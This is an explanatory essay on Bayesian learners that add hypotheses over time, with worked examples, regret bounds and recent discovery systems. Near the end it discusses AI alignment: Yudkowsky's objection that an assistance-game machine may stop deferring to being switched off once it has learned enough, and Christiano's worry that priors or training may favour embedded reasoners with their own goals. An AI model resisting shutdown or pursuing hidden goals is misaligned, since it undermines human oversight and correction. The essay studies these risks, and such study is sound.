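Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the catch-all but leave its numbers unknown. They write τ for its prior, and multiply the prior that each listed hypothesis would otherwise have had by 1 − τ. The probability that the catch-all gives to the data is unknown too. Every posterior therefore contains unknown quantities, but these cancel when the inspector compares two listed hypotheses:

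posterior of A / posterior of B = (prior of A × probability of the data under A) / (prior of B × probability of the data under B).

She can still conclude that a careless kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one, but she can't say how probable either is.

When she thinks of the contaminated strips, she gives the new hypothesis the prior she thinks it should have had before the tests, then scores it on the five results she already has. She doesn't need to test any more dishes. With equal priors, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times (1/0.00032) as probable as a careless kitchen with good strips. The ratio between the probabilities of the two old hypotheses stays the same.

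Wenmackers and Romeijn also describe a "silent" version, which leaves the catch-all out of the calculations and lets the learner choose a new hypothesis's posterior directly. They find that this allows too much freedom, because the old data need not affect the choice. They recommend ignoring the catch-all in ordinary learning and working out a new hypothesis's prior in retrospect when the learner adds it.

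They accept that their method determines what the inspector should believe only on the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses she has listed. That is awkward if she has to decide whether to close the restaurant, since the decision may depend on the probability that she has overlooked something.

### Keeping the old ratios

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a similar principle, which they called *reverse Bayesianism*. Ordinary updating removes possibilities and rescales the rest, while reverse Bayesianism adds possibilities and reduces the old probabilities in proportion. If a new hypothesis gets probability p, the learner multiplies every old probability by 1 − p, so a hypothesis that was twice as probable as another still is.

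Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson objected with an example along these lines. You see your partner, who claimed to be working late, go into your best friend's house, and you suspect an affair. Then someone suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair now seems less probable relative to their just being good friends. You had already considered both of these possibilities, so the ratio between their probabilities has changed, and the change seems reasonable.

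In Anna Mahtani's counterexample, someone is singing in the shower of a flat. As far as you know, only Bob and his landlord live there, and you think the two are equally likely to be the singer. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, "the singer is a tenant" is as probable as "the singer is Bob". Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant. If all the old ratios stay fixed, the landlord must remain as probable as Bob and also as probable as "a tenant". Both can hold only if the second tenant has zero probability of being the singer.

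The food inspector's case is similar. Contaminated strips give no information about the kitchen, so once she is almost sure that the strips were contaminated, the odds that the kitchen is careless fall from 3.2 million to 1 back to about even. The ratio between her two original hypotheses does not change, because both include the assumption that the strips were good.

A defender of reverse Bayesianism can therefore apply the rule only to fully specified hypotheses, such as "careless kitchen and good strips". This seems to work for a learner whose hypotheses each give a probability to every sequence of observations, since adding another hypothesis doesn't change what the old ones predict. It is less useful to people, who often notice an assumption only when they begin to doubt it. Even where the rule works, it doesn't determine p, the number the learner needed.

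### Data from before the hypothesis

The inspector counted the five tests in favour of a hypothesis she thought of afterwards. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesians have trouble explaining how this can be right. On their account, data support a hypothesis if learning the data raises the hypothesis's probability. But someone who already knows the data gives them a probability of one, so taking them into account again leaves the hypothesis's probability unchanged. Yet physicists count the anomaly in Mercury's orbit as support for Einstein's theory of gravity, although astronomers knew about the anomaly long before the theory existed. Philosophers call this the *problem of old evidence*.

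Daniel Garber replied that the support comes from discovering that the theory explains the old data. Wenmackers and Romeijn are sympathetic, but they point out that a recent version of this reply assumes that the theory already has a probability. They think the old data support the new theory because the set of competing theories has changed. The five positive tests favoured a careless kitchen when the only alternative was a careful one, but they count against it once contaminated strips are included as a hypothesis.

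The opposite worry is that this counts the data twice. The five positive tests led the inspector to think of contaminated strips, and she then used the same tests to support the idea. This seems harmless here, since the hypothesis is simple and she could easily have thought of it beforehand. But someone could also propose that the first five dishes test positive and all later ones negative. That hypothesis fits the five tests just as well, so with an equal prior it would get the same posterior as contaminated strips.

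Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prove that hypotheses of this kind can stop a learner from ever settling on the truth, even if the truth is already in its class. In their example, a coin is fair and the learner's class includes the hypothesis that it is. From time to time, someone proposes a new hypothesis that matches every past toss exactly and strongly favors one outcome for the next toss.

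After 30 tosses, the fair-coin hypothesis assigns the record a probability of about one in a billion, while the new hypothesis assigns it a probability of one. Even if the new hypothesis gets a prior only a millionth as large as the fair coin's, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in its favour, and the learner adopts its bad forecast. Later hypotheses have to share a shrinking reserve of prior probability, but the proposer can make up for this by waiting a little longer before adding each one. The learner's forecasts then go wrong infinitely often.

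This can't happen if the learner eventually stops adding hypotheses, because from then on it is an ordinary Bayesian with the true hypothesis in its class. Sterkenburg and de Heide also note that real researchers would be unlikely to keep adding hypotheses while the old ones were doing well. But a learner can't know that it has found the true hypothesis and can stop adding more.

Their solution is to give every newcomer the learner's own past score. The learner acts as if the newcomer had given the old data the same probability as its own forecasts did. The newcomer then starts with a posterior equal to its prior and has to earn any further probability on new data. If it gets a probability of p on arrival, the total loss of a learner that adds it is at most

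−log₂(1 − p)

bits higher than if it had kept to the old hypotheses. That is one bit if p is one half. If all newcomers draw on a single reserve of one half, they cost at most one bit *together*, however many there are. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that once someone has formulated the truth, the learner's forecasts of the next symbol converge to the true probabilities.

The drawback is that the learner ignores good evidence along with bad. If the inspector followed this rule and gave the contaminated strips a probability of one half, she would need positive results from five more dishes to reach the odds of 3,125 to 1 that Wenmackers and Romeijn give her immediately. That is little trouble for an inspector, but having to wait for new observations of Mercury would be a serious burden for an astronomer.

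### Whether any hypothesis is really new

Hutter thinks the universal prior solves the whole problem. It already gives weight to the computable hypotheses that nobody has thought of yet, and those weights don't depend on when someone thinks of them or what data are known by then. Old data therefore support a hypothesis exactly as new data would.

Hutter adds that the prior automatically penalises hypotheses tailored to the data. A program that reproduces 30 random tosses has to store them, which usually takes about 30 bits. These extra bits lower the program's prior weight by about as much as its perfect fit raises its score.

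This doesn't help a limited learner find the hypothesis in time. The inspector hadn't thought of contaminated strips, and a prior for a hypothesis is useless to someone who hasn't calculated what the hypothesis predicts. Hutter says only that expansion is unnecessary "at least theoretically", and he accepts that any practical approximation of the universal prior will be crude.

A limited learner can assign weights the way the universal prior does. It can choose a programming language before seeing any data and reserve a weight of 2^(−ℓ) for every program of ℓ bits. When someone proposes a program, the learner gives it this weight and scores it on all the data so far. The program's odds against each old hypothesis are then the same as if it had been in the class from the start.

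This also protects the learner from the misleading new hypotheses in Sterkenburg and de Heide's example. Suppose the fair coin has a weight of one half and all programs share the other half. By Ville's inequality, if the coin is fair, the probability that the combined odds of all the programs against it ever reach 20 to 1 is at most 5%. This holds no matter which programs people propose or when they propose them. In their example, a new hypothesis's weight depended only on the order in which it was added, so the proposer could choose it after seeing the tosses without reducing its weight.

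The protection depends on fixing the language in advance. Someone who chooses the language afterwards can give a short program to any hypothesis, including one that lists the record.

### What it costs to be late

Even if a newly added hypothesis gets the right posterior, the learner can't change the forecasts it made before adding it. Suppose the learner uses its old class for the first m symbols, then adds a hypothesis H with a reserved weight w and scores it on all the past data. Let d be the extra loss from those early forecasts, which is the learner's loss on the first m symbols minus H's loss on the same symbols.

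From then on the learner forecasts with the mixture

S(x) = (1 − w) · P(x) + w · H(x),

where P(x) is the probability that the old class as a whole gave to the sequence x. The learner's total loss has two parts:

1. Its loss on the first m symbols is −log₂ P(first m symbols).
2. Its loss on the later symbols is −log₂ S(all symbols) + log₂ S(first m symbols).

As in the proof of the regret bound, S is at least w · H, so −log₂ S(all symbols) is at most H's total loss plus −log₂ w. The other two terms together are the logarithm of S/P on the first m symbols. H gave those symbols 2^d times as much probability as P did, so this ratio is 1 − w + w · 2^d. The result is

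regret against H ≤ −log₂ w + log₂(1 − w + w · 2^d).

If d is positive, the last term is at most d, so the regret is at most −log₂ w plus the extra loss accumulated before the new hypothesis was added.

This simple sum often overstates the regret, because the two losses overlap. A hypothesis with a tiny weight would have had little influence on the early forecasts, so the learner loses little by not having it then. The full formula shows that the regret is at most one bit above the larger of −log₂ w and d.

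For example, suppose the learner's only hypothesis is a fair coin and the data are 010101... An alarm that sounds when a bettor's wealth reaches 1,000 goes off after toss 11, and the learner adds the hypothesis "0 and 1 alternate, starting with 0". By then the learner has lost 11 bits, while the new hypothesis would have lost none. If the reserved weight is 2^(−20), the learner's total loss is at most 20.003 bits, however long the sequence continues, compared with at most 20 bits if the hypothesis had been included from the start.

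The learner could also ignore the reserved weight and give the new hypothesis a probability of one half when it is added. The learner then loses at most one more bit, or at most 12 in total. The table shows how the limits change if the hypothesis is added at other times.

| Tosses before the learner adds alternation | Limit on total loss, reserved weight of 2^(−20) (bits) | Limit on total loss, one half on arrival (bits) |
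|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 |
| 11 | 20.003 | 12 |
| 20 | 21 | 21 |
| 100 | 100 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 |

If the new hypothesis gets the reserved weight, a delay of up to about 20 tosses hardly matters, and each further toss of delay adds one bit of loss. If it gets probability one half on arrival, every toss of delay adds one bit, but the learner doesn't need time to build up confidence in it. With the reserved weight, the new hypothesis still has a posterior of only about 1 in 500 after toss 11, and the learner loses nearly one bit per toss for several more tosses.

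Giving the new hypothesis a probability of one half reduces the learner's loss by 8 bits in this example, but every false hypothesis then gets one half too. Each false hypothesis can add as much as one bit to the loss, so a hundred of them can add as much as a hundred bits. If a false hypothesis gets a probability of 2^(−20) instead, and its past score is no better than the learner's own, it adds at most about a millionth of a bit. For hypotheses like alternation, giving one half therefore reduces the total loss if there are fewer than about eight false hypotheses for every true one. The reduction is larger if the right hypothesis has a long program, but long programs are also the easiest to tailor to past data.

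A learner that expects more false alarms can use Sterkenburg and de Heide's shared reserve and hand it out slowly. If the reserve is one half and the nth newcomer gets a fraction 1/(n(n+1)) of it, all the false alarms together add at most one bit to the learner's loss. Suppose alternation is the tenth newcomer and again arrives after toss 11, and the nine false ones before it never changed the learner's forecasts. It then starts with a probability of 1 in 210, which adds at most about 8 bits to the 11 already lost. The total is about 19 bits, slightly less than with the reserved weight of 2^(−20), but it would be about 32 if alternation were the thousandth newcomer.

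## Systems that start with few hypotheses and add more

A learner can give a new hypothesis a probability only after someone or something has come up with it. Russell's proposal that a machine should look for new explanations when its old ones fail needs a source of those explanations. Researchers have studied learners that get new hypotheses from a random process, a person or a language model.

### Drawing theories from an implicit prior

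*Learning Agents with Evolving Hypothesis Classes* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) describes a learner that works only with the theories suggested to it so far. Some process suggests them one at a time. This process could be an algorithm or, as a model of science, the whole scientific community. The learner's prior over all possible theories is implicit in how likely the process is to suggest each one.

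Each theory is made up of laws. A law uses the record and the next action to predict some features of what happens next, and may leave the others open. In Sunehag and Hutter's example, an agent wants coffee. One law predicts that walking to the kitchen will take the agent to the coffee machine, and a rival law predicts that it will end up on the street. Neither predicts whether the machine will be crowded. The agent predicts that from correlations between features, such as the machine being less crowded after five on a Friday.

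The learner repeats these steps:

1. It adds any newly suggested laws to its working set.
2. It combines laws into complete descriptions of the environment, and picks the description that promises the most reward.
3. It acts in the way that is best according to this description.
4. If an observation contradicts a law, it removes that law and picks again.

Step 2 uses the same optimism that makes some agents explore. It works because observations never contradict the true laws. Once all the true laws are in the working set, the chosen description predicts at least as much reward as the true one. If no observation contradicts the chosen description, the agent gets the predicted reward, so it does as well as possible, even if the description is wrong about things the agent never encounters. Otherwise, the agent removes at least one false law.

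The number of laws therefore limits the number of mistakes. Suppose the environment has ten features, and the process has produced three rival laws for each, one of them true. These laws combine into 3¹⁰, or 59,049, descriptions of the environment. But only 20 of the 30 laws are false, so the agent can make at most 20 mistakes. Each false law produced later can add one more.

The limit applies to the number of mistakes, regardless of how serious they are, and Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that optimism carries big risks. The method also requires laws that make definite predictions, since no sequence of tosses strictly contradicts the hypothesis that a coin has a 0.6 chance of heads. The correlations deal with chance, but Sunehag and Hutter assume that the learner already has them and the right features. They say this is unrealistic because a learner also has to find useful concepts. When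 an observation contradicts a law, the concepts the law uses may be at fault.

### Unconceived alternatives

In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford raised the problem of *unconceived alternatives*, which is that scientists may believe a theory only because they haven't thought of a better one. Sunehag and Hutter accept that this makes science irrational by a strict Bayesian standard, which requires a positive probability for every possible theory. They defend a weaker standard:

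- Scientists are more likely to suggest a theory if the evidence makes it more probable.
- They judge each suggested theory by how well it fits the evidence.
- They choose experiments that will eventually refute false theories.

A false theory can last a long time if it is useful and nothing contradicts it, but someone eventually thinks of a better one.

How long this takes depends on the process that suggests theories. In Sunehag and Hutter's ideal version, the probability of suggesting a law τ is

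2^(−K(τ | earlier laws)) · (probability that τ is true, given the evidence),

where K(τ | earlier laws) is the length of the shortest program that writes down τ when given the laws already suggested. The second factor can't exceed one. So if the program needs 40 bits, the probability is at most about one in a trillion per suggestion, however strong the evidence, and the average wait is at least a trillion suggestions. If scientists already know a similar law, the program may need only 10 bits, and the wait could fall to about a thousand suggestions. The process can therefore find variations on known laws quickly, but a theory unlike any earlier one may take far too long.

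Even this assumes that the process can express the true theory. If a law needs a concept that is missing from the learner's features, the process will never generate that law. No program can calculate K either, so a real process can only approximate the ideal one. Sunehag and Hutter assume, but don't show, that science works roughly like this.

Their reply gives a reason to expect science to improve if it keeps producing new theories, but much less reason to believe today's best theory, because nobody can tell whether the true theory has already been proposed.

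### Reweighting a class that keeps changing

Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2024), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, built DynamicHedgeAIXI, an agent that gets new hypotheses from a person. It approximates AIXI with models based on context trees. The trees branch on yes-or-no questions about the record, such as whether the infection rate is above a certain level, and not just on the last few symbols. A person supplies new questions, and the agent gets new models from them.

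The agent judges models by how well they predict its rewards, and updates their weights by Bayes' rule without rescaling them to add up to one. If the agent's own total log loss so far is L bits, a new model starts with a weight of

2^(−L).

This is Sterkenburg and de Heide's rule of giving every new model the learner's own past score. If the agent has n models and has never dropped one, their weights add up to n · 2^(−L), so the new model starts with a probability of 1/(n+1). When the agent has no room for another model, it permanently drops an old one. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over its current models.

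The guarantee compares the agent with a sequence of models that switches only to models that have just arrived. The total squared error in the agent's estimates of future reward has a limit that grows in proportion to

k · H³ · ln N,

where k is the number of switches, H is how many steps the agent looks ahead, and N is the number of models it has ever had. Going from a thousand models to a million only doubles this limit. The average error per step therefore falls to zero if switches become rare enough.

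However, the theorem averages over data that this same sequence of models produces. It therefore applies only if the agent has the true model at every moment, although which model is true may change when a new one arrives. This is still a form of realizability, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the time before a person supplies a good model.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 contacts between them. At each step the agent saw test results for some of the people. It had 11 possible actions, which were doing nothing, vaccinating various groups and quarantining the most central people for one step. It lost one point for every positive test, lost more points for its actions, and earned 2,266 points, two per person, if it ended the epidemic.

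Yang-Zhao and colleagues prepared a list of informative questions and a list of uninformative ones, and ran the experiment without a real person. Every 4,000 steps, the agent dropped the model with the lowest weight and received a new one that had already trained on the previous 4,000 steps. At first, 5% of a new model's questions came from the informative list, and this share rose by five percentage points with each replacement.

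Over five runs, the agent's rewards stayed flat until useful models were added, then rose. They rose sooner than in a version where each new model started with the low weight of the model it replaced. Both versions did far better than U-Tree and PARSS-DT, two methods that divide situations into types using one question at a time. Between steps 40,000 and 60,000 of one run, a new model twice gained the highest weight.

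DynamicHedgeAIXI was less successful at rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, where only two questions matter. U-Tree found those questions quickly, while DynamicHedgeAIXI was unstable at first, probably because each new model took weight away from good ones.

The epidemic experiment shows that the agent can quickly recognise a better model, but the experimenters had arranged for it to keep receiving better models. Yang-Zhao and colleagues admit that their approach puts "a huge burden of learning" on the human expert. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adapts the agent to settings with several agents and suggests that an automatic process could supply new features in place of the expert.

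### Formulas from a language model

Language models can write plausible formulas and programs quickly, and several recent systems use them to propose hypotheses. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system and tests it on simulated scientific problems. The language model, Claude Opus 5.5, receives two to four data points and proposes 12 formulas with unknown coefficients. A numerical program then calculates the *evidence* for each formula, which is the probability that the formula gives to the data, averaged over a prior for the coefficients. The formulas have equal prior probabilities, so their posterior probabilities are proportional to their evidence.

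The program then picks the experiment it expects to reveal the most about the formulas and their coefficients. Claude sees the result, the probability of each formula and the errors each one still makes, and proposes three more formulas. The system keeps the 12 formulas with the most evidence and repeats the process. In one task, the initial formulas did not include the true law, 1 − e^(−kx). Claude proposed it after nine data points, and it became the most probable formula. Another formula was more probable for a while, but the true law later became the most probable again.

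Yuh and colleagues tested their system on 28 tasks in four groups. They compared it with Claude making predictions directly and with one or two other discovery systems per group, which also used Claude. After 18 to 34 data points, their system had the lowest average prediction error in every group. It also found the exact formula more often than its main competitor, LLM-AutoSciLab, which never found one outside the enzyme reaction group. The comparison is weaker for the ecology and statistics group because LLM-AutoSciLab gave usable predictions in only 8 of 15 runs there.

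In a separate study, Yuh and colleagues tested how much the Bayesian scoring helped. In each of 217 runs, they put the true formula on a list with 11 that Claude had proposed, and supplied 20 data points. The table shows how often Claude picked the true formula and how often that formula had the highest Bayesian score.

| Tasks | Runs | Claude picked the true formula | The evidence picked the true formula |
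|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme reactions | 90 | 89 | 87 |
| Ecology and statistics | 27 | 5 | 17 |
| Forces and motion | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| Altered laws of physics | 70 | 63 | 55 |
| All | 217 | 172 | 184 |

The scoring helped prediction more clearly. When Claude picked a formula and its coefficients, the average error was 61% of the error from Claude's direct predictions. Bayesian fitting of the coefficients reduced this to 37%, and also choosing the formula by its evidence reduced it to 21%. But choosing by evidence was worse than Claude at finding the true formula in two of the four groups, and it missed the true formula in 33 runs where that formula was on the list.

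Equal priors also don't penalize a formula that Claude has tailored to the data it has seen. Limiting each formula to six coefficients and 15 mathematical operations leaves less room for such tailoring, but it also excludes some true laws.

### What the proposer leaves out

Claude had to write its formulas in a restricted mathematical language, which could not express the true law in four of the 28 tasks. For example, the law for light passing through a polarising filter needs a sine or cosine, which the language for that group of tasks lacked. Yuh and colleagues included these four tasks when they measured prediction error but not when they counted exact formulas. The system also fixed the kind of random noise for each task, so Claude couldn't propose a different one.

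*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction to short formulas by having a language model write whole simulation programs. Its system, ModelSMC, keeps a population of programs and weights each by the probability it gives to the data. ModelSMC copies programs with higher weights more often, and the language model revises some of the copies.

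In one test, Wahl and colleagues took a simulation of how the kidneys regulate potassium and replaced its description of the hormone aldosterone with a constant. They gave the system real measurements from five time points on each of four diets. In every run, the programs with high weights described a feedback mechanism much like the one that had been removed. That mechanism was already in the literature, so the language model may have learned it in training. Wahl and colleagues leave open whether such systems make new discoveries or mainly rediscover what is known.

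The weights show how strongly the data favour one mechanism over another, but they did not lead to better-fitting programs. A version that revised one program at a time, without a weighted population, had a better median fit on all three test problems, though Wahl and colleagues describe the results as comparable.

They also prove that an idealised version of the system converges to the correct posterior as the population grows. The proof assumes that the language model can generate every program with a positive posterior probability, similar to Sunehag and Hutter's assumption that the process eventually produces the true hypothesis. Language models normally give every possible text some probability, but that probability can be too small for the model to generate a given program in practice. If a program is 100 words long and the model gives each word a probability of one in ten, generating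 that exact text takes about 10¹⁰⁰ attempts on average.

The same program can usually be written in many ways, which improves the odds that the language model will propose it. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) accounts for this by treating programs that give the same results on a chosen set of inputs as one hypothesis. Even so, ModelSMC generated only about 150 new programs per run in a test on nerve cells, so a hypothesis that turns up much less often than once in 150 programs will probably never appear. Wahl and colleagues say that the language model's ability to propose relevant programs is a bottleneck.

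It is hard to predict which hypotheses a language model will miss. Because it learned from what people have written, it is probably better at applying an idea from one field to a problem in another than at finding an idea nobody has had. Such systems may therefore help more with alternatives that a particular scientist hasn't thought of than with those that all scientists have missed.

### How small the class should be

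Keeping few hypotheses saves a lot of computation. Yuh and colleagues' system refits up to 12 formulas after each experiment, and on two groups of tasks it allows up to ten minutes per fit. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) models how people learn rules for transforming lists of numbers. A model limited to five proposals from a language model predicted people's accuracy on 250 such rules far better than a method that searched up to 500,000 programs. This suggests that people also consider few hypotheses, though it doesn't show that doing so makes them more accurate.

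With a small class, the order of the data can affect the conclusion. When people try to guess the rule behind a series of numbers that starts with 30, 31 and 33, they tend to think of numbers around 30 and stick to this idea even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. An exact Bayesian learner with a fixed class would reach the same posterior in either order. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced the effect with a small, changing set of hypotheses. Reducing the set from 70 hypotheses to 20 reproduced the stronger effect seen in people who had to remember other numbers at the same time.

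A small class also needs less data, because the learner has less to estimate. One might expect misspecification to cancel this advantage, since finding even the best available hypothesis could be harder if the truth might be almost anything. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, show that it usually isn't much harder. They calculate the smallest expected regret that a learner can guarantee against the best hypothesis in its class when the true source belongs to a broader class. This regret is the largest value of

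(information that the data give about the source) − (average divergence of the source from the hypothesis class)

over all ways of spreading probability over the possible sources. Sources far outside the hypothesis class increase the information, but they increase the divergence by more. The worst case therefore comes mostly from sources in the class or just outside it, and the regret is about the same as if the truth were in the class. Vituri and Feder credit earlier papers with this result for learners that forecast a whole sequence, and extend it to learners that forecast the next observation from a batch of data.

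The table shows their results for a learner that forecasts a coin toss from a sample of about 1,000 tosses.

| Biases in the hypothesis class | Possible true biases | Guaranteed regret on the next toss (millionths of a bit) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 707 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 to 1 | 708 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 723 |

Allowing the truth to lie outside the class raises the regret by only 0.2%, but this regret is measured against the best hypothesis in the class, not against the truth. If the true bias is 0.9, the best hypothesis in the smaller class is 0.75, which adds an expected loss of 0.105 bits per toss, almost 150 times the regret in the table.

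The learner that achieves this guarantee may also use forecasts from outside its own class. Vituri and Feder find that restricting it to averages of its own hypotheses adds a fixed penalty in examples with coins and with sources whose next symbol depends on recent ones. They also cite a counterexample in which each observation has infinitely many components, but the learner's hypotheses let only one component's average vary. There, the theorem's lower bound on total regret grows like log n and its upper bound like (log n)², so the theorem no longer shows that the broader class makes little difference.

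We can use these results to compare starting with a small class of hypotheses and starting with a large one. Suppose the small class has one unknown parameter, and its best hypothesis loses 0.1 more bits per observation than the truth. The large class has 100 parameters and contains the truth. Learning d parameters typically adds about (d/2) · log₂ n bits of extra loss over n observations. If the learner has already fitted the parameters to n observations, the extra loss over the next l observations is about (d/2) · log₂(1 + l/n) bits.

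The table shows the approximate total loss beyond that of someone who knows the truth. In the last column, the learner adds the large class after 1,000 observations, fits its parameters to the old data and gives it a probability of one half.

| Observations | Small class only (bits) | Large class from the start (bits) | Large class added after 1,000 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 105 | 498 | 105 |
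| 10,000 | 1,007 | 664 | 272 |
| 100,000 | 10,008 | 830 | 438 |

Starting small and adding the large class later does best here, because most of the large class's loss comes early, when it has many parameters and little data. But this advantage depends on how the learner scores the large class when adding it. Over the first 1,000 observations, the large class's forecasts would have lost 393 bits more than the small class's. If the learner counted that loss, the large class would not catch up until about 6,000 observations. DynamicHedgeAIXI avoids this problem by training a new model on old data without scoring it on that data.

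The advantage also depends on someone proposing the large class early enough. If nobody does until after 5,000 observations, the total loss after 10,000 rises from 272 to about 557 bits.

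## Accurate predictions from a wrong description of the world

A learner that finds good hypotheses in time will forecast its data well, but people often want more from it. They may want to know something that never appears in the data, such as what another person wants. A learner can be wrong about this without ever making a bad forecast.

This worry came up in the discussion of Russell's proposal that machines should serve a person's preferences while staying uncertain about what those preferences are. Rohin Shah's newsletter describes this as an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to infer it from what she does. While the machine is very unsure whether an action would be good for her, it has a reason to let her switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the machine will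 eventually have learned all it can, and will then simply act on what it believes. Shah answered that this is a problem only if those beliefs are false, because otherwise the machine will know that people don't like to be killed.

The *ontology* of a hypothesis is the kinds of things and hidden quantities it uses to describe the world. One reader of the newsletter pointed out that a machine might predict people as well as we do, or better, with an ontology in which "human" and "killed" are not natural categories. It might then attribute preferences to a person that she doesn't have. Shah holds that such a failure is a false belief about her reward, so his answer already covers it. The reader is wary of calling a hypothesis "wrong" if it makes the same predictions as the right one, because people might conclude that a reasonable-sounding universal prior and a lot of data would get rid of "wrong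 ontologies".

Shah's use of the word is consistent, but it makes his condition harder to meet. If false beliefs about reward include some that never cause a bad forecast, more data may not correct those. Whether data can help depends on how the true hypothesis differs from the false one.

### Three ways to agree with the data

Two hypotheses may agree on every possible observation, like the two coin-tossing machines, one of which reports the opposite face. The universal prior guarantees good forecasts in this case, but not the right description. No observation can change the odds between the two hypotheses, which depend only on the lengths of their programs. If the false description is 10 bits shorter, the learner will always favour it by 1,024 to 1, though this does not make its forecasts worse.

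Two hypotheses may also agree so far and diverge later. The universal prior then limits the total error but not its timing, so a bad forecast can come when it does the most harm.

Finally, two hypotheses may make the same forecasts but give different values to a hidden quantity that someone needs to know. A learner can then forecast perfectly and still have the wrong value. A new kind of experiment would sometimes reveal the difference, but in some cases nothing would.

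| Where the hypotheses differ | What the universal prior promises | When an alarm for failed predictions sounds |
|---|---|---|
| In no possible observation | good forecasts, but not the right description | never |
| In later observations | a limit on total error, but not on when errors come | only after bad forecasts |
| In a hidden quantity | good forecasts, but not the right value | never, unless new data depend on the quantity |

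### Hidden quantities

Statisticians call a hidden quantity in a model a *latent variable*. Steinhardt gives the example of economists who use sales figures to estimate how much buyers value different drinks. Buyers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. The model may then attribute the preference to something else that happens to vary with temperature. Its estimates of what buyers want may become less certain, or the estimated values of the drinks may become more similar, making purchases seem more random.

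To illustrate the last effect, suppose 90% of buyers choose the cold drink on warm days and 10% on cool days, with equally many purchases on each. A model that omits temperature fits the overall share of 50% by treating the average buyer as indifferent. This gives the correct total sales but misdescribes almost every buyer. Now suppose a price rise divides each buyer's odds of choosing the cold drink by three. The model predicts that the drink's share will fall from 50% to 25%. The actual share falls to 75% on warm days and about 4% on cool days, or 39% overall.

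The universal prior would help with part of this problem. A learner that used it could detect that cold drink sales rise and fall in long runs, and its hypotheses would include some with a hidden temperature variable. But its hypotheses are programs that print sales figures, and no part of such a program has to represent what buyers want. One program might model buyers' wants, another their habits, and a third the molecules in their bodies. Someone who wants to know the buyers' preferences still has to find them in the program, if they are there.

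Steinhardt suggests judging a hidden quantity by whether it leads to good predictions in many different situations, including ones that never occurred. The learner would then have to be right about any aspect of buyers' preferences that would change their behaviour in one of those situations. He admits that it is unclear how to train a learner this way, since nobody observes the situations that never occurred. Holding in many settings also doesn't show that a relationship is causal. A commenter gives the example of siblings' eye colours, which are reliably related although neither causes the other.

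### Preferences that behaviour cannot reveal

Steinhardt's test cannot settle a quantity that makes no difference to behaviour in any situation. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that preferences can be like this. They describe a person by a reward R, which is how good each outcome is for her, and a planner p, which turns a reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). We can define another planner that treats every reward as its opposite:

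p′(R) = p(−R).

Then p′(−R) is the same as p(R), so a person with the planner p′ and the reward −R behaves exactly like a person with the planner p and the reward R in every situation. If p is perfectly rational and always chooses the best option, p′ is perfectly anti-rational and always chooses the worst.

Suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 12¢ and a staple at 88¢. She refuses to trade a staple for four paperclips because she would lose 40¢. An anti-rational Harriet who dislikes paperclips and staples by the same amounts would gain 40¢ from the trade, but she refuses too, because she always does what is worse for her. Robbie should give staples to the first Harriet and take them away from the second. He can't tell which Harriet he is dealing with by asking her, because speaking is also behaviour and both would give the same answers.

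A preference for short programs doesn't help much either. The two descriptions differ only by a couple of minus signs, so their programs have nearly the same length and similar weights. If the weights are equal, Robbie calculates that giving Harriet a staple is worth ½ × 88¢ − ½ × 88¢, which is zero, and the same is true of everything else it could do for her.

Simplicity can even favour a useless answer. One hypothesis is that Harriet is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever she does. Its program needs little more than a description of her behaviour. Any other pair of planner and reward that fits her behaviour also determines it, so no such pair can have a much shorter program, and the true pair may have a much longer one.

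Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about people that it cannot get from observing their behaviour. People make such assumptions all the time, for example that others mostly try to get what they want. A designer could build this one into Robbie's prior, and it would rule out the anti-rational Harriet at once. But Robbie's conclusion about her reward would then depend on that assumption, and a mistake in the assumption would not show up as bad forecasts. The newsletter's reader is right that expanding the class to the universal prior would not give Robbie a true belief about Harriet's reward.

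### A reasoner with a better prior

Christiano thinks a poor prior can produce wrong descriptions in another way. Any two universal priors agree after enough data, but they can differ widely before that. He argues that drawing programs at random gives a rather bad prior, even in a sensible programming language. A reasoner who knew nothing about its world could improve on this prior just by thinking. It could start from "I think, therefore I am" and ignore every program that doesn't explain its existence, or in which nothing it does matters. This would exclude the vast majority of programs and leave more probability for the real world.

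The universal prior also gives weight to programs that contain a reasoner with a better prior. Suppose a direct description of the observations takes 10,000 bits, while the reasoner might give the same observations a probability of 2^(−9,000). If the program for the reasoner takes 600 bits, the description that uses it takes 9,600 bits in total. The learner will then give this description 2⁴⁰⁰ times as much weight as the direct one. It will describe its data as the reasoner's forecasts, though the data come from a lawful world with no such reasoner behind them.

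The reasoner's forecasts are good, since that is how it gained its weight. Christiano worries that the simplest good reasoners will probably have goals, and so may extend what they have learned to new questions in ways that people would not accept. He expects the same of neural networks, whose built-in preferences among hypotheses are also worse than a thoughtful person's. Training may therefore favour a network that has learned to reason with a better prior of its own. He is unsure how serious this problem is in practice.

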